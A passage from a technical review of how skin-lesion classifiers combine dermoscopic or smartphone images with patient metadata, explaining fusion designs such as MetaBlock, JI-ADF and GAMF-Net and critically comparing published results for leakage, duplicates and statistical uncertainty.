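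W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. For a lesion on the face, the network could learn to multiply a channel that responds to the skin ridges of palms and soles by nearly 0, and a more relevant channel by nearly 1. The idea comes from the squeeze-and-excitation network, which computes similar multipliers from the image itself.

In MetaNet, the metadata affect the diagnosis only by scaling the image features. Multiplying a channel that is zero leaves it at zero, so a patient's age cannot add evidence for melanoma if the image shows none of the relevant patterns. It can still raise the melanoma score by shrinking a channel that counts against melanoma. MetaNet is therefore poorly suited to risk factors such as a family history of melanoma, which raises the probability of melanoma whatever the lesion looks like. Concatenation can represent that effect with a single weight.

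The multipliers still scale the channels when a patient's record is empty. If the layers had no constant terms, a row of zeros would halve every channel, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. Li and colleagues avoid empty records by filling in every missing value.

Pacheco's MetaBlock gives the metadata more freedom. Pacheco and the thesis supervisor, Renato Krohling, published it as a journal article in 2021, and later studies often use it as a baseline. It computes two numbers per channel from the metadata, a scale f(m) and a shift g(m), each through a single layer:

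new x = σ( tanh( f(m) × x ) + g(m) )

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) squeezes its input to between −1 and 1. A negative scale reverses a channel, so that a strong pattern counts as a weak one. A strongly negative shift pushes the channel towards zero, which in effect turns it off. The shift also has an effect where the image value is zero, so patient data can contribute evidence of their own in MetaBlock, unlike in MetaNet.

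In an example with invented numbers, Pacheco uses metadata that give one channel a scale of 0.181 and a shift of −0.008. An image value of 0.628 becomes 0.114 after scaling, 0.113 after tanh, 0.105 after the shift and 0.526 after the sigmoid. The same steps turn an image value of −0.971 into 0.455. The gap between the two values shrinks from 1.6 to 0.07, so the classifier needs larger weights to separate them. This compression happens whether or not the metadata are informative.

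Pacheco encodes an unknown sex as (0, 0). If every field is blank and coded as zero, f and g equal their bias terms, but the image features still pass through both squashing functions. MetaBlock therefore never reduces to the original image-only network.

### Attention between image and metadata

In MetaNet and MetaBlock, the metadata modify the image features, but not the other way around. In attention-based designs, each input can modify the other. The network computes three vectors from each input, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one input's query and the other's key determines how much of the other's value to mix in.

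In pure cross-attention, the image's query meets only the metadata's key, and the reverse. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Joint-Individual Fusion Structure with Fusion Attention Module for Multi-Modal Skin Cancer Classification*, let each input attend to itself as well. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *JI-ADF*, adapted the method to the paired dermoscopic and close-up images of MILK10k. They write the central step as:

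U = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d ) V

Q, K and V each have one row for the images and one for the metadata, and d is the length of a row. Softmax turns each row of matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which gives a two-by-two table of weights. If the weights in the image row are 0.9 and 0.1, the new image vector is 0.9 times the image row of V plus 0.1 times the metadata row. Several heads do this calculation in parallel, each with different weights.

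By this stage the network has condensed all the patient's data into one vector, so the attention weights cannot distinguish age from body site. Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues keep the metadata features separate. Their network divides a 224-pixel image into 196 square patches and applies attention to the patches and features together, so it can relate an individual feature to a particular area of the image. This approach needs more training examples, and PAD-UFES-20 has only about 1,500 images left after they remove incomplete records.

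Attention can produce poor mixtures when the link between image and metadata is weak. Both Tang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a bypass, a second path that carries the original image and metadata vectors around the attention step. In JI-ADF the joint vector is:

joint vector = W · [x ; m] + r(o)

The brackets stand for concatenation, o is the output of the attention heads, and r is a small layer. If r(o) were zero, only ordinary concatenation would remain.

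"Joint-individual" refers to the classifiers. The network has one for the joint vector, one for the image features alone and one for the metadata alone, and training penalizes the errors of each. This keeps the image branch able to diagnose without help. To reach a final answer, JI-ADF averages the three sets of probabilities with weights that it chooses anew for each patient:

P = α_image × P_image + α_joint × P_joint + α_metadata × P_metadata

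Suppose the image classifier gives the invented patient an 18% probability of melanoma, the joint classifier 25% and the metadata classifier 40%. Weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 give a combined probability of 24%, while weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 35%. A small network sets the weights using only the three classifiers' scores. The weights can therefore depend on how confident the classifiers are, but the network receives no direct information about whether a field was blank or whether a confident answer rests on a shortcut.

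A classifier that uses only metadata is particularly vulnerable to label leakage. Tang and colleagues used three datasets, one of which, the Seven-Point Checklist collection, has 14 metadata entries that include checklist features and how the doctor managed the lesion. The checklist features are a doctor's reading of the lesion, and management usually follows from the suspected diagnosis. A metadata classifier that receives such fields can look very accurate without using any patient history.

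### Late fusion

Late fusion lets the image network finish its diagnosis before the patient data enter. Nunnari and colleagues trained two common networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on dermoscopic ISIC 2019 images. Each produces eight probabilities, one per diagnosis. The researchers attached the 11 metadata values and gave the resulting 19 numbers to a separate classifier:

diagnosis = T(p₁, …, p₈, m₁, …, m₁₁)

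For T, Nunnari and colleagues tried several standard methods, including boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the image network's melanoma probability is above 15% and whether the patient is over 60. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team settled on 500 trees of up to six questions each. They also tried random forests, which combine the answers of independently grown trees, and a support vector machine, which fits boundaries between the diagnoses.

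Decision trees handle thresholds and combinations of variables well. They can learn that age matters only when the image is suspicious, which a single layer applied to concatenated image features and patient data cannot represent. They also train in minutes, and a hospital can refit them without changing the image network. The winner of the 2024 competition on total-body photographs fed image scores into boosted trees.

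The weakness is that eight probabilities carry little information about the image. Two lesions may both get an 18% probability of melanoma, one because of an irregular pigment network and the other because of a blurred photograph. The trees receive the same value for both, so the metadata cannot change how the model interprets a visual pattern. Nunnari and colleagues also tested small neural networks on the 2,048 values from a layer just before the probabilities, which keeps more of the detail. These networks did better overall than the trees.

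Late fusion can also go wrong when both stages are trained on the same images. Nunnari and colleagues used the same data split for both stages, so the trees learned from the image network's scores on images it had been trained on. Networks are usually more accurate and more confident on such images than on new ones, so the trees probably learned to rely too heavily on the image scores. A common precaution is to train the trees on scores for images that were not used to train the network.

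The two opinions can also meet without a trained classifier. One team in the review by Höhn and colleagues estimated a probability from the patient data alone and multiplied it by the image network's probability. Under conditional independence, Bayes' rule gives:

P(D | I, M) is proportional to P(D | I) × P(D | M) / P(D)

Simply multiplying the two probabilities leaves out the division by P(D), the overall frequency of the disease. Both probabilities already include that frequency, so the product includes it twice and makes rare diagnoses seem less likely than they are.

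Nunnari and colleagues avoided the problem of missing data by using only the 22,480 of 25,331 images with complete records, but a clinic must also handle cases like the 11% they excluded. Some boosted-tree programs, including XGBoost, which they tested, can learn which branch a missing value should follow at each split, though this again lets the model learn from the fact that the value is missing.

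### Residual fusion

In residual fusion, the image network produces its result as usual, and the metadata add a correction to it. Two designs from 2026, both for smartphone images, apply the correction at different points.

Barua and colleagues correct the features. They convert the image and metadata vectors to the same length, 512, and compute:

fused features = x + g × m

In this equation, m is the converted metadata vector, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The gate g holds 512 numbers between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the image and metadata vectors together. Each number sets how much of the matching metadata entry is added to the image features, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Because the gate depends on the image, the same patient age can change the image features differently for different lesions.

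The invented patient still has x = (2, 1) and image weights of 0.5 and −1.5, but the constant is now −1 because the score has to be sensible from the image alone. The image-only score is −1.5, or 18%. If the converted metadata is (0.4, −0.8) and the gate is (0.5, 0.25), the correction is (0.2, −0.2) and the fused features are (2.2, 0.8).

score = (0.5 × 2.2) − (1.5 × 0.8) − 1 = −1.1

The result is 25%, the same as with concatenation, but the designs differ when the metadata are missing. If the correction is zero in that case, the result is the image-only 18% instead of the 7.6% that concatenation gave.

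But the correction need not be zero, because the metadata branch has constants of its own and can turn a row of zeros into a nonzero output. If it produced a correction of (−0.6, 0.4), the score would be −2.4 and the probability 8.3%, almost as low as with concatenation. Adding a negative number to an image feature can cancel it as effectively as scaling it down, so absent metadata can still suppress the image signal. Barua and colleagues argue that this can never happen because the gate does not scale the image features, but that is true only of the gate alone. In their tests, a model trained only on complete records fell from a balanced accuracy of 80% to 44% when they removed all the metadata. Training on records with deliberately blanked fields prevented most of that loss.

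GAMF-Net, by Zhuo and colleagues, corrects the scores instead. It sorts ten fields into three groups: age, cancer history (two fields), and the lesion's site and symptoms (seven fields). The image network first computes a score, or logit, for each of the six diagnoses. A separate small network for each group then proposes a correction to all six scores, based on the group's fields, the share of them that has values, and the image features:

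final logits = image logits + Σ a_g × correction_g

The sum runs over the groups. For a group with at least one recorded value, the weight a_g is 1 divided by the number of such groups. For an empty group, it is 0. If all the groups are empty, the sum is zero and the model returns the image prediction. Two further measures protect that prediction. The last layer of each correction network starts with all its weights at zero, so training begins from the image-only model. The training objective also penalizes errors in the image logits alone, at 0.3 times the weight of the main penalty.

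In the running example, the image score is again −1.5. If the corrections from the three groups are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.8, their average is +0.4 and the final score is −1.1, a probability of 25%. If the cancer history, which contributed the −0.2, is left blank, the average of the other two is +0.7 and the probability rises to 31%. Part of this rise is an artefact of averaging. Removing only the history's contribution would give 26%, and the rest of the rise occurs because age and symptoms now count for a half each instead of a third. Under Bayes' rule, a missing fact does not change the weight of the others.

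Returning exactly the image prediction when the form is completely blank is an advantage over the other designs. Zhuo and colleagues could not measure how well this works on their test data, because every PAD-UFES-20 record contains an age and a body region, so two of the three groups are never empty. The equation also doesn't limit the size of a correction, so a model trained on leaking or unrepresentative fields could still overrule a correct image diagnosis unless the form is completely blank.

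The table compares the designs on the invented patient. Its figures illustrate the equations and do not measure accuracy.

| Design | Metadata known | Metadata missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concatenation, blank age coded as 0 | 25% | 7.6% |
| Concatenation, blank age filled with 54 | 25% | 19% |
| Residual features, correction becomes zero | 25% | 18% |
| Residual features, misleading correction remains | 25% | 8.3% |
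| Residual scores with an availability rule | 25% | 18% |

### Pretraining on matched images and metadata

Patient data can also shape the image network before it learns any diagnosis. Christopoulos and colleagues developed SLIMP, which learns to match each lesion's image with its own metadata. They trained it on the total-body crops of SLICE-3D. One network turns the image of lesion l into a vector w_l, and another turns its metadata into a vector h_l of the same length. Training minimizes this loss:

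loss = −log [ exp(s(w_l, h_l) / τ) / Σ_j exp(s(w_l, h_j) / τ) ]

The similarity s is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum covers up to 100 sampled lesions from the same patient. The loss is small when an image is much more similar to its own metadata than to the metadata of the patient's other lesions. A matching term compares each lesion's metadata with the images in the same way.

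SLIMP also uses a patient-level loss. It averages the vectors of a patient's lesions into a summary and trains that summary to match the patient's own general data, such as age and sex, rather than another patient's. The lesion loss has a weight of 0.9 and the patient loss 0.1. Like the ugly duckling sign, the patient loss treats a person's lesions as a group. However, when SLIMP later classifies a single lesion, it does not compare it directly with the patient's other lesions.

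The matching needs no diagnoses, although the researchers used them to include every malignant lesion of a sampled patient in the training batch. To move to another dataset, they retrain only the input layers, since the images and fields differ. A simple classifier then receives the image, lesion and patient vectors joined end to end, so the final step is again concatenation.

On SLICE-3D images held back from training, SLIMP ranked the correct metadata first among more than 40,000 candidates 45% of the time. Most of the lesion metadata are measurements of the same images, such as colour and border, which makes the matching easier. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything from the patient's history.

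The same caution applies to SLIMP's method for datasets without metadata. It searches SLICE-3D for the lesion metadata vector most similar to the new image, then for a matching patient vector, and uses both in place of the missing metadata. The two vectors may come from different people, and neither comes from the patient being diagnosed. They can help the classifier by expressing the image in another form, but they cannot supply the patient's unrecorded age or family history.

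### What each design does without metadata

| Design | What the metadata can do to the image evidence | What happens when all metadata are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Shift the scores; also interact with the image if hidden layers follow | Placeholder values enter the sum, and the result differs from an image-only prediction |
| Channel reweighting (MetaNet) | Shrink image channels | The multipliers stay active, set by placeholders or constants |
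| Gated modification (MetaBlock) | Scale, reverse or shift image channels | Learned constants replace the patient's values, and the squeezing functions still alter the image features |
| Attention with three classifiers (JI-ADF) | Mix with the image vector; also produce a separate diagnosis | The image classifier still works, but the other two continue to influence the average |
| Late fusion with trees | Override the image scores through learned rules | The trees need a rule for blanks; the image network's own probabilities remain available |
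| Residual features (Barua and colleagues) | Add to image features or cancel them | The image features pass through, but an unwanted correction may remain |
| Residual scores (GAMF-Net) | Add one correction per group of fields | The model returns exactly its image prediction |
| Matched pretraining (SLIMP) | Shape the image network in advance; later join it by concatenation | The model can use the image vector alone or borrow metadata vectors from SLICE-3D |

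## Comparisons with and without patient data on research datasets

The most direct way to measure what patient data contribute is to train the same network with and without them, using the same images and training settings. On dermoscopic images, such comparisons mostly show small gains from age, sex and body site, and some show none. On smartphone photographs with longer patient records, the gains reach 15 points of balanced accuracy, but nearly all of that evidence comes from the 1,373 patients in PAD-UFES-20.

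### The first 11 studies

The table lists the 11 studies that Höhn and colleagues reviewed in 2021, ordered by number of images. For tasks with several diagnoses, sensitivity is the average across them. The review does not give the image type for the two entries marked "own collection".

| Task | Images | Patient data | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Melanoma or not | 300, dermoscopic | Age, sex, size | Accuracy | 61.0% | 85.0% |
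| Five classes | 808, dermoscopic and ordinary | Sex, site, elevation | Sensitivity | 52.7% | 60.4% |
| Basal cell carcinoma or not | 1,199, own collection | Age, sex, site, size, elevation | Accuracy | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| Six diagnoses | 1,612, smartphone | Age, site, elevation, symptoms, changes | Accuracy | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Five diagnoses | 2,917 (test set only), dermoscopic and ordinary | Age, sex, site | Accuracy | 72.1% | 72.0% |
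| High or low melanoma risk | 5,289, own collection | Age, sex, size, duration, changes | Accuracy | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Malignant or benign | 5,405, dermoscopic | Age, sex, site, "melanocytic" | Accuracy | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| Melanoma or not | 6,302, dermoscopic | Age, sex | Accuracy | 84.8% | 85.9% |
| Seven diagnoses | 10,015, dermoscopic | Age, sex, site | Sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.6% |
| Seven diagnoses | 16,720, dermoscopic | Age, sex, site | Accuracy | 79.3% | 80.4% |
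| Eight diagnoses | 27,665, dermoscopic | Age, sex, site | Sensitivity | 72.5% | 74.2% |

Yap and colleagues, who used the 2,917 test images, were the only team to find no real improvement. When they added patient data, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about three images. They suggested trying other patient data, such as the number of moles, the share that are atypical and any history of melanoma.

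At the other extreme, Ruiz-Castilla and colleagues reported a rise from 61% to 85% on 300 images. Their image network had only two convolutional layers, a weak baseline that left a lot of room for improvement. The sample is also very small. If a fifth of the images went into the test set, the 61% would be based on 60 lesions, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Gains from adding patient data were smaller in studies with larger datasets. They ranged from 6 to 24 points in the four studies with fewer than 2,000 images, and from 1 to 2 points in the four with more than 6,000. One explanation is that a network trained on more images makes fewer mistakes for the patient data to correct. The small studies also tended to record more informative patient data, such as elevation and symptoms, while the large ones had little beyond age, sex and site. Publication bias could produce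 the same pattern, because small studies that find no gain may go unpublished, and Höhn and colleagues say they cannot exclude it. The results in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Label leakage probably contributed to one of the larger gains. Bonechi and colleagues added a field recording whether melanocytic cells were present and found it the most informative of their four fields. This field reveals part of the diagnosis, although it does not determine whether a lesion is malignant.

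Average sensitivity can also rise while sensitivity for some diagnoses falls. When Li and colleagues added age, sex and lesion site as inputs on HAM10000, average sensitivity over the seven diagnoses rose by 2.2 points. Sensitivity for dermatofibroma rose from 63.6% to 84.6%, which adds 3 points to the average. If both figures come from the same network, sensitivity for the other six diagnoses fell slightly on average, and melanoma was among those that declined. HAM10000 has 115 dermatofibroma images, so a test set with a fifth of them would contain 23, and about five more correct diagnoses would account for the rise in dermatofibroma sensitivity.

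### Nine networks on dermoscopic images

Ahammed, Cui and colleagues report a larger comparison on dermoscopic images in *Skin Lesion Classification Using Dermoscopic Images and Clinical Metadata* (2025). They trained nine networks on 17,060 images, half of them labelled melanoma, and tested them on the 10,982 test images of the 2020 ISIC competition. The patient data were age, sex and body site. They trained each network both from scratch and after pretraining on a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the AUC for melanoma.

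| Network | From scratch, image only | From scratch, with metadata | Pretrained, image only | Pretrained, with metadata |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.8400 | 0.8769 | 0.8722 | 0.8755 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.8358 | 0.8630 | 0.8651 | 0.8540 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.8451 | 0.8457 | 0.8759 | 0.8500 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.8314 | 0.8786 | 0.8754 | 0.8851 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8361 | 0.8838 | 0.8339 | 0.8698 |
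| ResNet-50 | 0.8277 | 0.8534 | 0.8204 | 0.8521 |
| MetaFormer-0 | 0.7430 | 0.7564 | 0.8645 | 0.8531 |
| MetaFormer-1 | 0.7412 | 0.7869 | 0.8523 | 0.8568 |
| MetaFormer-2 | 0.7717 | 0.7305 | 0.8727 | 0.8463 |
| Mean | 0.808 | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.860 |

Patient data helped eight of the nine networks trained from scratch, by 0.023 on average. Most teams use pretraining because it usually gives better results. With pretraining, patient data helped five networks and hurt four, with an average gain of 0.001. If the nine differences are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about −0.016 to +0.018, so the experiment is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

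The best AUC from a pretrained network was 0.8759 without patient data and 0.8851 with them. This comparison is weak evidence because each figure is the highest of nine results, which may partly reflect chance, and the two come from different networks. ISIC has not released the test labels, but if melanomas are as common in the test set as in the competition's training images, it contains about 190 melanomas. A single AUC near 0.87 would then have a margin of error of roughly 0.03. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, but a difference of 0.009 is still small.

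The paper's own summary is more favourable, concluding that models with metadata outperform image-only models across different architectures. Its main example is EfficientNet-B3, which scored 0.8851 when pretrained and given metadata, and 0.8314 when trained from scratch on images alone. Most of that difference comes from pretraining, which raises the image-only score to 0.8754. Metadata add the remaining 0.0097. The paper also reports that patient data improved every EfficientNet trained from scratch by 3% to 6%, but EfficientNet-B2 gained only 0.0006. Its analysis of how well the networks separate the two classes compares an image-only EfficientNet-B2 with an EfficientNet-B4 that received metadata, so it cannot show whether the metadata or the change of network made the difference.

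Two choices in building the training set may have distorted the results. Ahammed and colleagues labelled every malignant record they added as melanoma, although the ISIC archive also contains basal and squamous cell carcinomas. These cancers have their own typical ages and body sites, so the networks may have learned links that do not hold for melanoma. Among the added records, the team also chose non-melanomas with complete metadata but describes no such requirement for melanomas. Any missing site, coded as "unknown", would then have indicated melanoma. That link would be useless or harmful on the competition's test images, so a cleaner training set might show a larger benefit from patient data.

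### When metadata alone score below chance

Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis (2026), in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*, found a clearer gain on HAM10000. They used a Swin Transformer, which applies attention to small patches of the dermoscopic image, and concatenated its output with age, sex and body site. Accuracy was 88.6% with the image alone, 11.1% with metadata alone and 92.6% with both.

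That last figure is surprisingly low. Of the 2,014 test images, 1,363 show nevi, so a program that always answered "nevus" would score 67.7%. Even picking one of the seven diagnoses at random would score 14.3%. The paper says only that the metadata-only model had "limited classification ability".

The likely cause is how the team handled rare diagnoses. They used a sampler that shows the network rare diagnoses more often, and they also weighted errors on rare diagnoses more heavily in the training loss. If the sampler shows every diagnosis equally often, it already removes the advantage nevi get from being common. If the loss weights are also inversely proportional to how common each diagnosis is, an error on a dermatofibroma counts 58 times as much as one on a nevus, because HAM10000 has 6,705 images of nevi and 115 of dermatofibromas. The network would then need very strong evidence to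 predict a nevus. An image can often provide it, but age, sex and site cannot, so the metadata-only model would assign most nevi to rare diagnoses. This explanation fits all three accuracies, but it is an inference because Pathirana and colleagues do not give the exact weights.

The 11.1% is therefore a poor measure of how informative the metadata are about the diagnosis. Balanced accuracy would have been better for a model trained to give all diagnoses equal weight, but the paper does not report it for the metadata-only model.

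The paper's metadata-only accuracy of 0.1113 is also inconsistent with a test set of 2,014 images, because 224 correct answers would give 0.1112 and 225 would give 0.1117. The team may have tested this baseline on different images. If the same is true of the image-only baseline, the gain of 3.9 points comes from comparing models tested on different images.

Pathirana and colleagues' gain of 3.9 points looks too large for luck alone. In *Less Is More*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained an image-only model on HAM10000 three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the runs. The gain is about two and a half times the typical difference between two single runs with that much variation. However, Pathirana and colleagues report only one run of each model and do not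 describe how they trained the baselines.

*Comparative analysis of multimodal architectures for effective skin lesion detection* (Das, Agarwal and Shetty, 2025) reports even better results on the same dermoscopic images, with accuracy of 77.0% from metadata alone, 92.0% from images alone and 98.9% from both. However, the metadata included how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis. In HAM10000, "follow-up" points to a nevus and "confocal" to a facial keratosis, so this field reveals the diagnosis. This leak and the different treatment of rare diagnoses probably explain much of the gap between 77% here and 11% in the Swin study.

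The test set may also contain copies of training images. Das and colleagues write that they split the images first and then balanced the training set to 6,000 images per diagnosis, copying rare cases and discarding some common ones. But a 70% training share of the 6,705 nevi is only about 4,700 images, so there would have been none to discard. Their flow chart shows the balancing before the split, which fits the numbers better. In that case, each of the 115 dermatofibroma images would have produced about 52 versions, and nearly every dermatofibroma in the test set would have had a near-duplicate in the training set. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore not good evidence for patient data or for any of the fusion methods in the paper.

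### Smartphone photographs with longer records

Three studies from 2026 compared models with and without patient data on PAD-UFES-20, and all three kept each patient's images on one side of the split. Zhuo and colleagues used a small image network, and Barua and colleagues used a much larger one. In *PRIMA*, Wang, He and colleagues converted the patient data to text and combined this text with the image features in a large language model. The table gives balanced accuracy over the six diagnoses, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

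| | Zhuo and colleagues | Barua and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image network | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Base | DINOv3 |
| Metadata fields | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Metadata only | – | 62.8% | 38.4% |
| Image only | 61.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Concatenation | 61.7% | 79.0% | – |
| MetaBlock | 67.5% | 75.8% | – |
| The team's own design | 70.1% | 82.1% | 72.0% |

Each team's own design beat its image-only model by 5 to 15 points. Results for the two standard methods differ much more. In Zhuo and colleagues' study, concatenation added only 0.1 points, and plain accuracy fell from 64.9% to 62.9%. In Barua and colleagues' study, concatenation added 11.7 points and beat MetaBlock.

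The number of fields is unlikely to explain the difference. When Zhuo and colleagues gave their model all 21 fields instead of ten, its balanced accuracy rose only from 70.1% to 70.6%. Implementation details probably matter more. Barua and colleagues pass the metadata through a three-layer network before joining it to the image features, while Zhuo and colleagues describe their version only as a conventional baseline. Barua and colleagues also adapted MetaBlock because a direct implementation performed poorly, so their figure may understate the original's performance.

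The accuracy of MetaBlock-SE, a later version that turns the patient record into a sentence, can depend heavily on the implementation. According to Barua and colleagues, its developers reported a balanced accuracy of 70.2%, but in tests by Zhuo and colleagues it reached 62.1%, barely above the image-only model. The image networks differed, so the tests were not an exact replication. Teams also usually spend more effort tuning the method they propose than the methods they compare it with, so rankings of fusion methods are less reliable than the finding that patient data helped at all.

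The metadata-only scores on the same dataset differ just as sharply. Barua and colleagues reached 62.8% with a small network trained on numerical columns, while Wang and colleagues reached 38.4% with a language model trained on medical text. The lower score therefore reflects the model at least as much as the data. The higher score is notable because it came within five points of the image-only network's score without using any images.

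Part of that success may come from the blank fields in PAD-UFES-20, since the incomplete records are almost all of non-cancerous lesions. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports excluding 804 of the dataset's entries because they had no sex label. The networks of Barua and colleagues and of Zhuo and colleagues can both detect blank fields, but neither study measures how much of the gain comes from these rather than from patients' answers.

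Patient data can also raise accuracy without raising balanced accuracy. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with another image network, EVA, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.3%, but balanced accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.9%. The model evidently got better at common diagnoses and worse at some rare ones, as expected from Bayes' rule if the model mainly uses patient data to infer which diagnoses are common. But the full system also trains the image network differently, so the patient data may not be the only cause.

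### Which facts about the patient helped most

Zhuo and colleagues trained their model on one group of fields at a time and then on all groups except one. Balanced accuracy on the smartphone images was as follows.

| Group of fields | Image plus this group only | All groups except this one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Cancer history (two fields) | 63.0% | 69.4% |
| Lesion site, symptoms, growth and elevation (seven fields) | 66.3% | 66.6% |

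The image-only model scored 61.5% and the full model 70.1%. Removing the seven lesion fields lowered the score most, by 3.6 points, but removing age, a single number, lowered it by almost as much, 3.3 points. Scores varied by 2 to 3 points between test folds, so it is uncertain which of the two helped more. The difference is clearer in plain accuracy, which fell by 6.1 points without the lesion fields and by 3.9 without age. Cancer history mattered least on both measures. Because the lesion fields include body site, the experiment does not show how much itching, bleeding or growth would contribute without it.

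The few studies of dermoscopic images that tested patient-data fields separately disagree on which fields help most. Li and colleagues got the largest gain on HAM10000 from body site, and their best result from site and age together. Adding sex made the model worse. On the same dataset, Sriwong and colleagues gained the most from age and little from sex, and adding site improved results slightly further. These differences are a few points at most.

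Patient data help least when two diseases affect similar patients. Pacheco and Krohling, whose 2020 study is among the 11 in the review, examined their smartphone dataset before training a model. They found that patients with basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma had very similar records, so they expected no improvement in telling the two apart. They expected more improvement for actinic keratosis, because patients with it always answered no when asked about pain. As expected, performance improved for actinic keratosis but hardly changed for the two carcinomas. It also improved for melanoma, nevus and seborrheic keratosis.

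Zhuo and colleagues found the same limit. Their full model correctly classified only 64 of the 192 squamous cell carcinomas and misclassified 96 as basal cell carcinoma. Its sensitivity and precision (the share of its squamous cell carcinoma diagnoses that were correct) were no better than the image-only model's. MetaBlock had a higher sensitivity for this cancer, 43% compared with the full model's 33%, but a lower overall balanced accuracy.

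### Repeated lesions and repeated patients

Comparisons are less reliable when the same lesion appears in both the training and test sets, because a network can recognize the lesion from training instead of diagnosing it. Patient data can make the lesion easier to recognize, since images of the same lesion normally share the same age, sex and site. HAM10000 often contains several images of one lesion. After removing two images with faulty outlines, Truong and colleagues counted 10,013 dermoscopic images of 7,468 lesions. They checked an existing split that had assigned images at random and found 765 lesions in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

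The problem is worse in SIIM-ISIC 2020, which has an average of 16 dermoscopic images per patient. *Fusion Anything* (2026), which describes a general model for combining different kinds of data, groups PAD-UFES-20 images by patient but splits SIIM-ISIC images 8:1:1 without mentioning such grouping. If images are not grouped, a patient with 16 images who appears in the test set would almost certainly also appear in the training set. Barua and colleagues note that patient-level splits were also not reported for several earlier methods tested on PAD-UFES-20, so the gains published for those methods may be too high.

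Merging collections can also introduce duplicates. Ahammed and colleagues removed 378 duplicates while assembling their training set, partly with a program that finds files with identical contents. Such a program would miss a cropped or resized copy, or a second photograph of the same lesion.

Overlap between the lesions in the training and test sets inflates the scores of both models, so its effect on the measured benefit of patient data is hard to predict. The benefit may be understated if the image-only model already recognizes most repeated lesions, because patient data can then add little. It may be overstated if the image-only model misses many of them and age and site help the combined model identify them.

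### Tuning and repeated training runs

Even with a clean split between training and test data, researchers can inflate a model's score by using the test data to choose which version to report. A network's test score fluctuates during training, so teams normally use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. Zhuo and colleagues did this in each of their five folds. Wang and colleagues instead chose the best version of each model using the same fold on which they reported results. Treating every method this way makes the comparison fairer, but all the scores are probably too high, and methods whose scores fluctuate more benefit more. Das and colleagues write that they used no validation set.

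Training settings can matter more than patient data. On dermoscopic images, Truong and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 66.7% when they randomly rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, and 57.1% when they did not. This difference of almost 10 points is several times the gain that most large dermoscopic studies report from adding age, sex and lesion site. Even a slight difference in training between models with and without patient data can therefore look like an effect of the patient data.

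Results also vary with the random seed used in training. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, changing only the seed produced a standard deviation of 2.0 points in balanced accuracy, so the difference between two single runs of the same model would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. A study that trains each model once and reports a gain of 2 points has therefore not shown that patient data helped. Ahammed and colleagues, Pathirana and colleagues, and Das and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds.

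Barua and colleagues trained each model with five seeds, so the differences between models can be compared with the variation between training runs. Concatenation beat MetaBlock by 3.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Concatenation beat the image-only model by 11.7 points, which is more than five times the standard error and too large to be explained by random variation between runs.

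### How one melanoma changes the result

Repeated training runs do not show how much a result depends on which patients are in the test set. Barua and colleagues used one split of the smartphone images, with 343 test images, of which eight show melanoma.

One more correct melanoma raises sensitivity for melanoma by 1/8, or 12.5 points, and balanced accuracy over the six diagnoses by a sixth of that:

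1/8 × 1/6 = 1/48 ≈ 2.1 points

Correctly classifying one more of the 129 basal cell carcinomas adds only 0.13 points. Barua and colleagues report that their method beats concatenation by 3.1 points, which is equivalent to correctly classifying one and a half more melanomas.

A model that detects 75% of melanomas in the long run would usually find between five and seven in a sample of eight, but four or eight would not be unusual. This variation alone gives the balanced accuracy a margin of error of about 5 points either way. When two models are tested on the same eight melanomas, some of the chance variation affects both, so the margin for the difference between them is usually smaller.

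Cross-validation reduces the problem because every image is used for testing. Zhuo and colleagues split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so the tests covered all 52 melanoma images. Their model's sensitivity for melanoma still varied by almost 10 points between folds. Wang and colleagues also used five folds and found that their method had the highest accuracy in every one, with a p-value of 0.03125. This is the smallest value their one-sided test can give with five folds, and it doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

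Zhuo and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in their model's lead over MetaBlock. They drew random samples of patients from each test fold 10,000 times, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recalculated the lead each time. The lead in balanced accuracy was 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 6.8. Because the interval includes zero, the result does not establish that their model is better by this measure. They found a clearer lead of 4.1 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.7, in macro F1, which combines sensitivity and precision and averages the result over diagnoses.

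They did not publish an interval for the comparison with the image-only model. If this difference is about as uncertain as the difference from MetaBlock, the gain of 8.6 points would have an interval of roughly 4 to 13 points. Patient data therefore very probably improved the diagnoses of these Brazilian patients, although the bootstrap covers only the choice of test patients and each model was trained only once. The interval also does not measure how much patient data would help at another hospital, or at a clinic that fills in its forms differently.

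## Competitions and tests on data from other hospitals

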